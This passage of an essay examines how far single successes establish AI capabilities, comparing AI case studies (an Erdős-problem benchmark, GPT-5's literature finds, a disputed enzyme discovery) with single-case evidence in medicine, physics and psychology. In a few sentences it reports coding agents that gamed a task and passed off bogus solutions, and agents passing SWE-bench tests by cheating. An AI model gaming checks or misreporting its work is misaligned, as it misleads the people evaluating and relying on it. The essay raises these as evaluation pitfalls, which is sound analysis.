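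The same thing can happen with multiple-choice tests. A model that is guessing has a 4% chance of getting at least nine of 20 questions right, but if a laboratory tests 20 such models, there is a 57% chance that at least one will do so.

Readers seldom know how many attempts there were, but they can work out how many it would take to make a fluke more likely than not. If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding by luck, it takes 69 attempts, which a developer could easily run in an afternoon. If the chance is one in a million, it takes about 690,000. At $20,000 per attempt, the cost of Carlini's compiler, that many attempts would cost about $14 billion, so selective reporting is not a serious objection to the claim that the compiler shows some ability.

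### FrontierMath Erdős

AI successes in mathematics have this problem too. Throughout 2026, people have announced AI solutions to some of the hundreds of problems that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports a warning from Tao, a leading mathematician, that people rarely report failures, so the announcements don't show how often AI succeeds. Tao also warned that the problems vary in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, and that many of the easier ones had never received serious attention. Someone who picks out the solved problems after the fact is therefore selecting tasks as well as runs.

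Epoch AI published a benchmark in September 2026 to deal with this. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes 68 conjectures that Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose in advance from 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. If models only had to answer "true" or "false", they could get about half of the conjectures right by guessing. Requiring a complete proof almost entirely removes that possibility.

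Five models each had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets and different setups, bringing its total to five. The table shows how often it succeeded, including the first attempts.

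| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 (disproved) | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 (proved) | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 (disproved) | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 (proved) | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 (proved) | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | no successes |

These results can look very different depending on which attempts a reader hears about. Someone who published only the cheapest success on each conjecture could claim that Astra solved five significant open problems for less than $1,600. All attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. Astra succeeded in 14 of its 20 attempts at the conjectures it eventually solved, a rate of 70%. With the 172 failures included, the rate falls to about 7%. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warns twice that the additional attempts are not a benchmark score.

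Astra's increase from two solved conjectures to five may be due more to longer attempts than to extra ones. Every success on the three additional conjectures cost more than $300, so none of them would have counted under the original budget. The experiment can't separate the two effects, because the budgets, the setups and the number of attempts all varied.

The 3% is also a poor guide to Astra's chance of solving any particular conjecture. If Astra had a 3% chance on each, it would practically never solve the same one six times out of six. A standard 95% interval for two successes out of 68 is about 0.4% to 10%. That interval describes a larger pool of similar problems, but Bloom chose these 68 by personal judgement. For the 68 themselves, only the variation between runs matters, and the repeated attempts suggest that Astra would solve conjectures 74 and 126 again.

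The benchmark run is weak evidence that Astra is better than the other models. Astra and Fable 5.1, for example, got different results on only two conjectures. If the models were equally good, Astra would have a one in four chance of winning both. Astra succeeded in all ten of its attempts at those two conjectures, which makes luck a less convincing explanation, but Fable 5.1 had only one attempt at each.

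The existence claim does not depend on these calculations. During the benchmark run, Astra disproved Conjecture 1, which concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The conjecture dates from 1931 and is probably the oldest of Erdős's problems that was still open. The score excludes the disproof because it exceeded the spending limit. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI had tracked spending at an older model's rates, which were about half as high. At the correct prices, the disproof had cost $405. Adamczewski and Bloom were right to exclude it from a score meant for comparing models under a fixed budget, but the disproof is still valid and should count when judging whether Astra can settle a famous open problem.

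More solutions followed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. That total includes solutions found with or without AI, and there is no matching count of failed attempts. It shows that the conjectures are being solved quickly, but 17 out of 68 is not a success rate for AI.

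### Does a single case need an estimate of variance?

Statisticians may rightly object that a single case provides no estimate of variance. The usual formula divides by the number of observations minus one, which is zero for a single case.

The objection defeats any claim about how often a system succeeds. One success in one attempt is compatible, at the 95% level, with any success rate from 2.5% to 100%, a range too wide to help someone decide whether to rely on the system. Kapoor and colleagues accept that open-world evaluations should complement benchmarks rather than replace them, and the need to measure success rates is one reason for this.

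An existence claim requires only a success rate above zero. One real success proves that, and no later run can change it. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) uses the same reasoning when it says AI's recent results in research mathematics "function as an existence proof", while offering a benchmark for the questions that remain.

The objection has some force when success is a noisy measurement. Whether an agent's method beats the published one depends on two scores that could have come out differently, whereas a Lean proof either passes the checker or fails. On one measure, the GPT-5 agent's best run in ResearchGym is convincing only because its lead was far larger than the variation the original researchers reported. If the variation had been as large as the lead, the same run would not have shown that the agent had found a better method even once.

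## Single cases as evidence in medicine, physics and psychology

Doctors, physicists and psychologists argued about single cases long before language models existed. Some of their best-known cases have held up and others haven't, so we can compare them to see what set the good ones apart.

### Treatments that work too well to need a trial

*When are randomised trials unnecessary?* (Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues, 2007) uses a single case to work out how much one success can prove. A child had a plastic bead stuck high in one nostril. The doctor asked for forceps, but the nurse suggested the "mother's kiss", in which the mother blows into the child's mouth while someone holds the clear nostril shut. The bead came out easily.

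They compare the speed of the cure with how long the problem lasted without treatment. The kiss takes less than ten seconds. If the bead had been stuck for two hours, it had stayed put through 720 periods of ten seconds. They count the zero cures in that time as half a cure, to avoid dividing by zero, which gives

rate ratio = (1/1) ÷ (0.5/720) = 1,440

If the bead had been about to come out anyway, the chance that it would do so in those particular ten seconds was 1 in 720.

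Glasziou and colleagues suggest accepting a treatment effect without a randomised trial when the rate ratio is above 10 and the p-value is below 0.01. The high ratio guards against confounding, in which some other difference between treated and untreated patients produces the apparent effect. Simulations suggest that confounding would have to be implausibly strong to explain ratios beyond 5 to 10. Non-randomised studies misled doctors about hormone replacement therapy and beta carotene, but the ratios in those studies were only around 2. Glasziou and colleagues present their thresholds as a rule of thumb that needs more testing.

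A case can pass one threshold and miss the other. In another of their examples, a port-wine stain, a type of birthmark, stays the same for ten years and then improves within three months of laser treatment. The rate ratio is 80, which passes. But by the reasoning used for the bead, the chance that the stain would improve in that three-month period is about 1 in 40, which is not below 0.01. A second patient with the same history would bring the chance down to 1 in 1,600.

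The method works for beads and birthmarks because they don't change much by themselves. Asthma and migraine come and go, so a patient who feels better after taking a pill might have improved without it. For such conditions doctors usually need a randomised trial, unless the effect is very large.

Even for the bead, one success is weak evidence of the success rate, because people are more likely to report successes than failures. Glasziou and colleagues found one case series, in which the kiss worked for 15 of 19 children. They consider this enough to recommend the kiss, but would still want randomised trials to compare it with techniques that work about equally well. They take the same view of an operation for severe heartburn. The share of patients with abnormal test results fell from 95% to 5%, so the operation plainly works, but only trials can show whether it works better than drugs.

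Very large effects in medicine often shrink as more trials are done. In *Empirical Evaluation of Very Large Treatment Effects of Medical Interventions*, Pereira, Horwitz and Ioannidis (2012) looked at about 85,000 sets of trial results. In nearly 10% of them, the first published trial had found a statistically significant effect with an odds ratio (the odds of the outcome with treatment divided by the odds without it) of at least 5. When they sampled these topics and added later trials, 90% of the effects became smaller, and the median odds ratio fell from 11.88 to 4.20. They used looser thresholds than Glasziou and colleagues, so this isn't a direct test of the rule. A median of 4.20 suggests that first trials more often exaggerated a real effect than found one where none existed.

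Doctors sometimes defend an untested treatment by comparing it to a parachute, which nobody would test in a randomised trial. Powell, Olivier and Prasad (2022), in *A novel trial methodology to test interventions with very large effect sizes*, cite a review that found 35 articles making this comparison for a specific medical practice. Researchers had already run randomised trials of 22 of those practices, and only six had positive results. Even imatinib, a leukaemia drug that restored normal blood counts in 53 of 54 patients in an early trial, went on to large randomised trials against the standard treatment. The early results were very good evidence that imatinib had an effect, but they could not show how much better it was than the standard treatment.

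### Harms that only the drug could have caused

A doctor can sometimes identify a cause from a single patient without knowing the timing or background rates. *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence* (Aronson and Hauben, 2006) describes four kinds of drug harm for which one well-documented report can be enough to establish the cause, and compares each to evidence at a crime scene.

| What the doctor finds | Example | Crime-scene comparison |
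|---|---|---|
| A deposit of the drug, or of something the body made from it | Urinary stones consisting of the drug triamterene | The culprit is at the scene |
| An injury in a telling place or pattern | Tissue damage where a chemotherapy drug leaked out of a vein | A witness saw the crime |
| Damage that a controlled test can reproduce | Skin that reacts to light where the drug has touched it | Investigators recreate the crime |
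| An infection by the same organism as the product contains | Sepsis from the live bacteria in BCG vaccine | The culprit's DNA is at the scene |

A stone that consists almost entirely of triamterene could not have formed without the drug, so the likelihood ratio is very high. Doctors still have to rule out that the drug was what Aronson and Hauben call an "innocent bystander", because a stone that contains only a little triamterene may have formed for other reasons and picked up the drug later. Aronson and Hauben also accept that a definitive case doesn't show how common the harm is, and that only further studies can measure the risk.

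### One photograph and one jump in current

Particle physicists have had two ways of showing that something exists, according to Galison (1999) in *What can particle physicists count on?*. Those in the image tradition photographed particle tracks in devices such as cloud chambers and bubble chambers, while those in the logic tradition used electronic counters and argued from statistics. In *Abbild und Logik*, Galison describes the image tradition's goal as a picture clear enough to serve as evidence for a new entity by itself. The traditions merged in the last quarter of the twentieth century.

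The discovery of the omega-minus particle in 1964 shows the image tradition at its best. Barnes and colleagues, in *Observation of a Hyperon with Strangeness Minus Three*, reported one event in a bubble chamber at Brookhaven National Laboratory. A theory developed by Murray Gell-Mann and others had accurately predicted the particle's properties (Physics Today, *Omega minus*, 1964). The discovery stood, and physicists in a later CERN experiment found 40 more, according to slides by Engelen (2024).

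Time's *The Eightfold Way* reports that the physicists looked through 100,000 photographs and that two showed the particle. A search that long can turn up strange pictures by chance, but an omega-minus is hard to imitate because it decays into a lighter particle, which decays in turn, and the tracks have to curve correctly and leave in the right directions at each step. Having a prediction to check the tracks against also helped. Engelen's slides mention a possible omega-minus decay from 1954, years before the theory existed, but the 1964 event became the discovery.

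A clear picture is of limited use to people who don't know what else could produce it. In the 1970s, physicists using the Gargamelle bubble chamber photographed neutrinos bouncing off quarks, then a new effect. Galison recounts that the physicists at first mistook such pictures for ordinary collisions caused by neutrons (*First neutral-current experiments*, 1983).

Blas Cabrera's apparent detection of a magnetic monopole is a well-known example of a single event that nobody could repeat. Paul Dirac had proposed the monopole in 1931, as a particle with only a north or only a south magnetic pole. At Stanford, Cabrera monitored the current in a small superconducting loop. A monopole passing through it would change the magnetic flux in the circuit by exactly eight of the smallest possible units. On 14 February 1982, with nobody in the laboratory, the chart recorder registered a jump within 5%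 of that size. It was the largest event in over 200 days of recording, according to Physics Today's *Cabrera counts flux quanta to find a Dirac monopole* (1982).

Cabrera considered rival explanations. Neither power cuts nor radio interference from a heat gun had produced detectable jumps, and there had been no earthquake that day. When he hit the detector with a screwdriver handle, two of 25 blows caused sizeable jumps, but the current then took hours to settle, unlike the clean step on the chart. He could not exclude a spontaneous release of stress inside the loop, since a 1% change in its inductance would have looked the same, and he told Physics Today that the event was "not yet a discovery".

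Cabrera then built a detector with almost 50 times the collecting area. In 1984, Physics Today reported that it had recorded nothing in almost a year, and that he conceded a monopole looked less and less likely. At the small loop's rate of one monopole per 200 days, the new detector should have recorded about 80. A rate based on one event could be badly wrong, but even if only one monopole passed through either detector in all that time, the chance that it would pass through the small one was only about 1 in 80.

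Later runs can't undo a real success, but they can be evidence about whether an apparent success was real if inspection has left a rival explanation open. Cabrera could check only one number on his chart, the height of the jump, and a small mechanical slip could have produced the same number. The omega-minus photograph, by contrast, contained a chain of tracks that had to be consistent with one another.

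### Patients studied one at a time

Much of what psychologists know about the mind comes from people with unusual brain damage. These patients are worth studying individually because no two injuries are quite alike, so a group average may describe none of its members. Medina and Fischer-Baum (2017) point out in *Single-case cognitive neuropsychology in the age of big data* that finding out exactly what a patient can and can't do may also take months or years of specially designed tests. They think single-case research has declined partly because this work usually produces only one publication.

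One patient can refute a general claim. If a patient can do task A but not task B, then A does not require the ability to do B. This inference holds only if both observations are correct.

The patient known as D.F. shows how a single case can be misread. Carbon monoxide poisoning had left her unable to recognise everyday objects, but she could still reach out and grasp them. Researchers took this as evidence that the brain has separate pathways for recognising things and for acting on them, and the theory became popular in textbooks. Marc Himmelbach and two colleagues later gave 20 healthy women the same tests. According to Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Can Stumble When They Make Conclusions from Examining Single Patients*, D.F. was substantially impaired at the motor tasks as well. She could grasp things, but researchers had called that ability intact without properly comparing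 her with healthy people.

This doesn't refute the theory, which other findings also support. But Himmelbach and his colleagues argue that without the evidence from D.F., many of those findings would fit other theories too.

Generalising from one patient to everyone is a separate problem. Bartolomeo, Seidel Malkinson and de Vito (2017), in *Botallo's error, or the quandaries of the universality assumption*, name it after the Renaissance surgeon Leonardo Botallo. In 1564 he announced that he had found a new passage in the heart. He took it to be part of normal anatomy, but it normally disappears after birth and occasionally persists in adults.

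Bartolomeo and colleagues describe a 1978 example in which two patients in Milan, asked to describe the Piazza del Duomo from memory, left out whatever was on the left side of their mental image. The researchers who studied them concluded that neglect, a condition in which patients ignore one side of space, comes from losing half of an internal map. A later study found the symptom in only about a third of patients with right-sided brain damage who neglected things they could see, so it was real but not typical of the condition.

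Bartolomeo and colleagues still defend single-case studies. They recommend repeating the detailed examination with several patients and analysing each one separately, because averaging would hide the differences that made the first patient interesting.

### One exceptional chimpanzee

Dacey (2020), in *Anecdotal Experiments*, doubts that animal psychology replaced anecdotes with experiments as completely as its researchers suggest when they say that this change made their field a science. Of 151 experiments published in four leading journals in 2019, 50 included ten or fewer animals.

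His main example is a 2007 study in which numerals flashed on a screen for a fraction of a second before white squares covered them. Participants had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. The researchers concluded that young chimpanzees have a better working memory for numerals than human adults. They had started with six chimpanzees, but this conclusion seems to rest on one, Ayumu. When the numerals stayed up for 650 milliseconds, his accuracy matched the human average, but most of the humans did better than he did.

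Dacey calls such studies "anecdotal experiments". The researchers control the conditions and record the results carefully, which makes the evidence better than a keeper's story about a clever monkey. But they may have picked the experiment they report from several, the result may not repeat, and the animals that get through the training are often exceptional. Statistics can show that Ayumu reliably beats a human average in certain conditions, but not that chimpanzees in general do.

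The case still supports roughly an existence claim, that at least one chimpanzee can do the task. Since he did it without language, the task doesn't require language. Dacey considers such conclusions useful but limited, because they often reveal little about how the animal did it.

An AI case study largely avoids the problem of generalising from one individual to its species. Every copy of Opus 4.6 is the same trained network, so if one copy can do something under given conditions, the model can. Generalising from one task to another, or from Opus 4.6 to other models, is as risky as generalising from the chimpanzee Ayumu to other chimpanzees.

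### Which conditions AI case studies meet

The cases suggest four conditions for relying on a single result:

1. **A known background.** Researchers know what would have happened without the supposed cause, or what else produces similar results.
2. **A large effect.** The result stands far above that background.
3. **A comparison.** Researchers have compared the result with a suitable standard, such as the same patient before treatment or healthy people taking the same tests.
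4. **An inspectable record.** Other people can examine the evidence for rival explanations.

A case study that strongly meets one condition can make up for weakness on another. The triamterene kidney stone needs no comparison group because people who don't take the drug never form such stones, but the study of patient D.F. needed one because calling an ability "intact" means it is as good as other people's.

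In the best AI cases, luck would almost never produce the result. Conjecture 1 in Epoch AI's Erdős benchmark had been open since 1931, and GPT-6 Astra disproved it in a run limited to 72 hours. The formula used for the bead gives a rate ratio of about 23,000. The formula is hardly necessary, though, because the disproof came directly out of Astra's run, as the triamterene stone came from the drug. Researchers know far less about how often rival explanations could account for a success, such as a model assembling a working compiler from code it had memorised.

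The size of the effect varies widely between AI cases. When an AI system writes a compiler that builds Linux, the effect is very large compared with what an incapable system would produce. The GPT-5 agent's 27% lead over the published method on one ResearchGym measure is too large to be chance, but a modest bias in how the two methods were set up or scored could produce it. The developers in METR's first trial were also judging a modest effect, and they got its direction wrong.

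Case studies of AI systems often lack relevant comparisons. Carlini compared Opus 4.6 with earlier Claude models, but not with human engineers who had the same tests and the same access to GCC. Showing that Opus 4.6 can write a compiler doesn't require that comparison, but showing that it writes compilers as well as an expert does. Similarly, researchers could not call D.F.'s grasping normal until healthy people had taken the same tests.

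AI researchers could keep better records of single cases than any of these fields. Cabrera had a line on a chart, but software can log every command an agent runs. Readers benefit only if someone publishes those logs. AI researchers can also repeat a case from the same starting point. D.F.'s injury could not be reproduced in another person, but someone with access to Opus 4.6 and another $20,000 could start the compiler project again from an empty folder.

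## Explanations of a success other than chance

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic. His owner, a retired schoolteacher, Wilhelm von Osten, asked him questions, and Hans tapped out the answers with a hoof. In 1904 a commission of 13 people, among them a vet and a circus manager, watched the horse and found no sign of trickery. Hans also answered strangers when von Osten was away, which seemed to rule out a secret signal from his owner.

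The psychologist Oskar Pfungst explained Hans's success in *Clever Hans* (1907, in German). He showed Hans numbers on cards, and Hans tapped the correct number 98% of the time when the questioner knew it, but only 8% of the time when the questioner didn't. Hans also failed when blinkers kept him from seeing the questioner. Without realizing it, people leaned forward very slightly to watch his hoof and straightened up when he reached the right number, and Hans stopped tapping when he saw them move.

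Hans would have passed a significance test easily. If a guessing horse has a one in ten chance on each question, it will get ten in a row right once in ten billion tries on average. A thousand more questions of the same kind would have made luck even less plausible without correcting the mistake. Luck averages out over many trials because it helps on some and hurts on others, but the questioners' movements helped Hans every time. Pfungst found the error by changing only what the questioner knew and checking whether Hans still succeeded.

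Hans did have an unusual ability to read tiny movements in people, but observers mistook it for a different ability. People who study AI systems can make the same mistake, so the argument for trusting a single case needs its third premise, that inspection excludes the rival explanations. Any rival explanation that remains likely limits how much a success can prove.

### Four rival explanations and how to expose them

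The most obvious alternative explanation is that the answer already existed and the system found or remembered it. Kapoor and colleagues point out that an agent with internet access may complete a hard engineering task through engineering skill or by looking up that particular task, and only skill would help it with a new task. They add that the problem gets worse over time because people keep posting implementations and hints online.

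The log should show any page an agent opened to look up the answer during its run. But the model may have learned the answer in training, which might leave no trace in the log, and cutting off internet access wouldn't rule this out. An evaluator then has to change the task so that a remembered answer would be wrong. For the C compiler, the evaluator could invent a small programming language and ask Opus 4.6 to write a compiler for it. The model could still use everything it knows about compilers, as a human engineer would, but it could not reproduce a finished one.

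A human may also have supplied the decisive step. Dimitris Papailiopoulos and his collaborators in effect tested this in March 2026, when they asked two coding agents to train a transformer (the kind of network behind language models) to work as a general-purpose computer. According to Kapoor and colleagues, both agents failed when they worked alone, and passed off solutions that gamed the task. With human guidance, one of them, Claude Code, succeeded, and the network it trained carried out multi-step computations that were not in the training data. Someone who heard only about the guided attempt might conclude that the agent could do the task alone.

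Comparing a run with help to a run without it is the best check, but it takes two runs. Recording every intervention takes only one. Kapoor and colleagues did this when they asked an agent running on Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They told the agent they would count unnecessary requests for help, and they counted one, when it couldn't find login details they had already given it. This lapse matters, though it is small compared with writing an app, because they had chosen the task to find out whether an agent could get through Apple's submission process, and keeping track of credentials is part of that. They were right to report that the agent came very close to doing the whole job, rather than that it did it.

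Help given before a run is easier to overlook than help given during it. Setting up the app-building agent took about eight hours of people's time and two practice runs. This setup doesn't undermine the result as long as the stated conditions include it.

People may have already done the hard part of a task by writing tests or code that the AI system can use. An engineer at Cloudflare used Claude to rebuild most of Next.js, a framework for making websites, on top of a different tool, Vite. According to the announcement, the rebuild reached 94% coverage and cost $1,100. Kapoor and colleagues note that later analyses found security problems and raised doubts that the result would carry over to other kinds of software, because it depended so much on tests and infrastructure that people had already built for Next.js and Vite. A thorough test suite spares an agent from working out what to build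 and when it has finished, which can be most of the job.

To see how much the tests contributed, an evaluator can rerun the agent without them, or give the same tests to a much weaker model. If the weaker model also succeeds, the first success is little evidence of the stronger model's ability. Carlini's compiler project provides partial evidence of this kind, since Opus 4.5 also had good tests and still could not compile any large real project. So the tests alone don't explain the success, though it may well have depended on them.

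Finally, the judge may have misread the output. This is an old problem in the study of animals. Dacey quotes George Romanes, a follower of Darwin, who passed on a second-hand story of ants that "rushed to the rescue" of another ant pinned under a stone. Romanes thought the story proved fellow-feeling, and does not seem to have asked what else might make ants gather round a stone. Dacey objects that such anecdotes already contain an interpretation, because anyone who writes "rescue" has decided what the ants were doing.

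Words like "built", "solved" and "discovered" can do the same in reports about AI. In February 2026 an OpenAI employee described how GPT-5.3-Codex had worked alone for 25 hours and produced a 35,000-line design tool. Kapoor and colleagues observe that his post offered no substantive analysis of what the product could and couldn't do, so readers had to trust that it was a working tool. Automated grading can also be wrong. Many of the solutions that agents produce for SWE-bench tasks pass the tests but would not satisfy the software's maintainers, and some agents pass tests by cheating. To test this rival explanation, someone with the relevant expertise and no stake in the outcome has to use the product or check the result, preferably without knowing who or what made it.

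### Hoop tests and smoking guns

Political scientists often have to explain a single event, such as a war or a tax reform, and can't run it again with one condition changed. They look for clues that they would expect under some explanations but not others. Stephen Van Evera, in *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997), calls a clue certain if it must appear when the hypothesis is true, and unique if it would appear only then.

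A hoop test uses a clue that is certain but not unique. The murderer must have been in town that day, so a suspect who wasn't is innocent, but thousands of other people were in town too. A smoking-gun test uses a clue that is unique but not certain. Someone seen holding a smoking gun over the body is almost certainly guilty, but most murderers avoid being seen that way, so the lack of such a sighting does little to clear a suspect. Van Evera also describes clues with both properties and clues with neither. The table applies all four types to the claim that an agent worked out a solution for itself.

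| Type of test | Example of a clue | If the clue turns up | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | The agent never opened a page containing the solution | The claim survives, with a little more support | The claim is nearly dead |
| Smoking gun | The log shows the agent finding the key idea by repairing its own failed attempt | The claim is nearly proved | The claim loses a little support |
| Doubly decisive | Without internet access, the agent solves new variants that defeat any remembered answer | The claim is nearly proved | The claim is nearly dead |
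| Straw in the wind | The agent's write-up credits no source | Slightly better for the claim | Slightly worse |

In *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (2017), Tasha Fairfield and Andrew Charman treat these categories as a matter of degree. They give each clue a likelihood ratio, which compares how likely the clue is under one hypothesis with how likely it is under a rival. A smoking gun has a very high ratio, and a failed hoop test has a ratio close to zero. Most real clues fall between these ideal types, and several moderate ones can add up to a strong case.

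### Two clues from one transcript

Suppose an agent with internet access has produced a correct solution to a hard mathematical problem. It either solved the problem itself or copied a solution that it found online or remembered from training. Before reading the transcript, an evaluator thinks copying is four times as likely as solving, so the probability that the agent solved the problem is 20%.

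The evaluator first checks the pages that the agent opened, and none of them contains the solution. She thinks this would be 95% likely if the agent had solved the problem. (The remaining 5% allows for an agent that solved it and then came across a published solution.) If it had copied, she puts the chance at 50%, because it might have copied from memory. The likelihood ratio is

0.95 ÷ 0.50 = 1.9

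which raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.475, or a probability of about 32%. Reassuring as it sounds, a clean browsing record has achieved rather little. Had she found that the agent did open a page with the solution, the ratio would have been 0.05 ÷ 0.50 = 0.1, and the probability would have dropped to about 2%.

Then she reads the agent's reasoning. The agent tried an approach, found a counterexample, and built its final argument to avoid that counterexample. She thinks a transcript like this would be 40% likely from an agent that had solved the problem itself, since many solvers would get there more directly, and 2% likely from one that had copied the solution. The ratio is 20, so the odds that the agent solved the problem itself become 0.475 × 20 = 9.5, a probability of about 90%.

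The 2% is the figure most open to dispute. Fairfield and Charman stress that the probability of each new clue must be estimated in light of the earlier ones. Since the agent opened no page with the solution, any copying must have been from memory, and a model that partly remembers a proof might well make false starts while reconstructing it. If that raises the 2% to 10%, the ratio falls from 20 to 4 and the final probability is about 66%. The transcript may also be an unreliable record of how the model got its answer, which is another reason not to set this figure too low.

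The calculation also includes only the two hypotheses. If a mathematician had put the key idea in the prompt, the agent might have produced the same browsing record and false start, and the 90% would mean very little.

A reader could fairly object that the evaluator made these numbers up. Fairfield and Charman admit that nobody can specify such probabilities unambiguously in qualitative research. They see the method as a way to train intuition and to find exactly where two people disagree. Here, someone who ends at 90% and someone who ends at 66% can agree on every fact in the transcript, and they can now see that they disagree about how models behave when they half remember a proof.

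### GPT-5 and the ten Erdős problems

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website Weil relied on for the problems' status, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems. Bloom's site had listed the problems as open only because he didn't know of those papers. Weil deleted his post.

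The claim that GPT-5 had solved open problems thus failed a hoop test, since a problem with a published solution isn't open. Ten independent proofs would have been far more impressive than one, but these ten results all had the same alternative explanation, just as all of Hans's correct answers shared one.

Two rival explanations both applied, since the answers were available online and the judge misread the result. The researchers who ran the searches had accurately described them as finding solutions to problems "listed as open". But "finding a solution" can mean either proving something or locating a paper, and by the time Weil posted, the problems were being described as unsolved rather than listed as open.

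GPT-5 still showed a useful ability, as Hans did. Some of these papers were old or obscure, or described the problem in other terms, and the specialist who ran the catalogue had missed them. "GPT-5 can find solutions in the literature that an expert overlooked" is an existence claim, and the ten papers are good evidence for it.

A similar announcement today should initially seem more likely to be true. According to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, AI agents now solve several long-standing Erdős problems a month, and GPT-6 Astra's results in Epoch AI's benchmark came with computer-checked proofs. But a proof checker rules out only the possibility that a judge misread the proof. A copied proof would also pass, so someone still has to search the literature. How convincing that search is depends on the problem. Many mathematicians would have noticed a published disproof of the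 famous Conjecture 1, while a proof of one of Erdős's minor questions could go unread in an old journal for decades.

### Anthropic's enzyme discovery

Anthropic announced the first result from its new biology laboratory on 23 September 2026. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) describes a group of viruses that carry an unusual enzyme next to a long series of repeated DNA sequences, and credits the discovery to Claude "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for years and had shared their unpublished findings with Claude.

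The enzyme is a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA. Anthropic calls the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases, and nobody yet knows what it does. It consists of the enzyme, a neighbouring gene for a protein of unknown function, and the array of repeats. The repeats attracted attention because CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool, also has them.

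Anthropic's account of the search is fairly detailed. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes how Claude agents searched a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins. About 950 agents ran for 21 hours. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that they found more than 200,000 reverse transcriptase genes and chose 20 candidates for a closer look. SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco* reports that the instructions asked for enzymes with undescribed partner genes and did not mention repeats. One agent sent another to examine the DNA beside an odd group of these enzymes. The second agent read the DNA as plain text, a string of the letters A, C, G and T, and called the region "spectacular" because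 it saw an array of repeats. It then counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them and compared them with known systems.

Mestre says he came across the enzymes in 2022 while looking for new reverse transcriptases. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that covers them, and his group had recognised the repeats more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. The group hadn't published this, but Mestre had given Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript on the system. New York Times reporters who reviewed his messages and files found that Claude seemed to have been extensively involved in his work. Another researcher in the field, Seth Shipman, confirmed that "many of us know about these systems".

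#### Whether it was new, and whether Claude found it

Much of the public argument has been about who was first, which is a different question from what Claude can do. Parts of the system were already known. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points to a 2021 paper that described such an enzyme in one virus, along with a neighbouring stretch of DNA that doesn't code for protein. Anthropic accepts that others had identified the enzyme but, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, claims that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the array and the additional protein. If Mestre's dates are right, Claude was not the first to recognise them.

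But an agent that rediscovers something without access to the earlier discovery has shown the same ability as one that discovers it first. The capability claim therefore depends only on whether Mestre's work, or someone else's knowledge, reached the agents.

Mestre thinks his unpublished material might have entered Claude's training data, or Anthropic's scientists might have given the search much more prior knowledge and direction than they suggest. He told CNN, in a report carried in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, that he now finds human direction more plausible. He also said he was not accusing Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and could not show that it had. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists have no access to them, and that it knew of no published description of the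 system.

#### What the clues are worth

Mestre's best clue to a leak is an overlap in method. Claude supported its finding with data from a 2022 experiment that recorded the RNA a virus of this kind produced while infecting a microbe. Mestre's group had analysed the same data a year before Claude did, and had told Claude about it. "The resemblance was striking to us," he told The New York Times, whose report The Irish Times republished.

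How strongly the shared choice of dataset suggests a leak depends on how many suitable datasets there were. If an agent working independently had dozens to choose from, the match would be strong evidence of a leak. If only one or two experiments had measured RNA from these viruses during infection, a competent agent might well pick the same dataset half the time. An agent that remembered Mestre's notes would pick it at most every time, so the match would be at most twice as likely with a leak as without one. Mestre concedes that coincidences happen and that everyone in the field does more or less the same things. Other groups do seem to be converging on such systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, mentioned that a team at Stanford had independently described a comparable but distinct one.

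Mestre also doubts that agents could have found the system so quickly, because it is rare and its RNA genes are hard to tell from random sequence. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because 950 agents working for 21 hours provide up to 20,000 hours of agent time. A person would need weeks or months for such a search, but the agents could complete it even if most of their time were wasted.

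Anthropic's best evidence that the agent made the discovery itself is the transcript, in which the agent reads raw DNA, expresses surprise at the repeats and then measures them, as a discoverer would. Yoon and colleagues also report tracing the behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA, which fits noticing a pattern better than recalling a manuscript. Neither piece of evidence is conclusive. Training on Mestre's drafts might make a model quicker to look at that stretch of DNA and treat it as interesting, even if it didn't recall the drafts themselves, and the transcript would look much the same. Outsiders also have to rely on Anthropic's reading of its own transcripts and its word about its training data.

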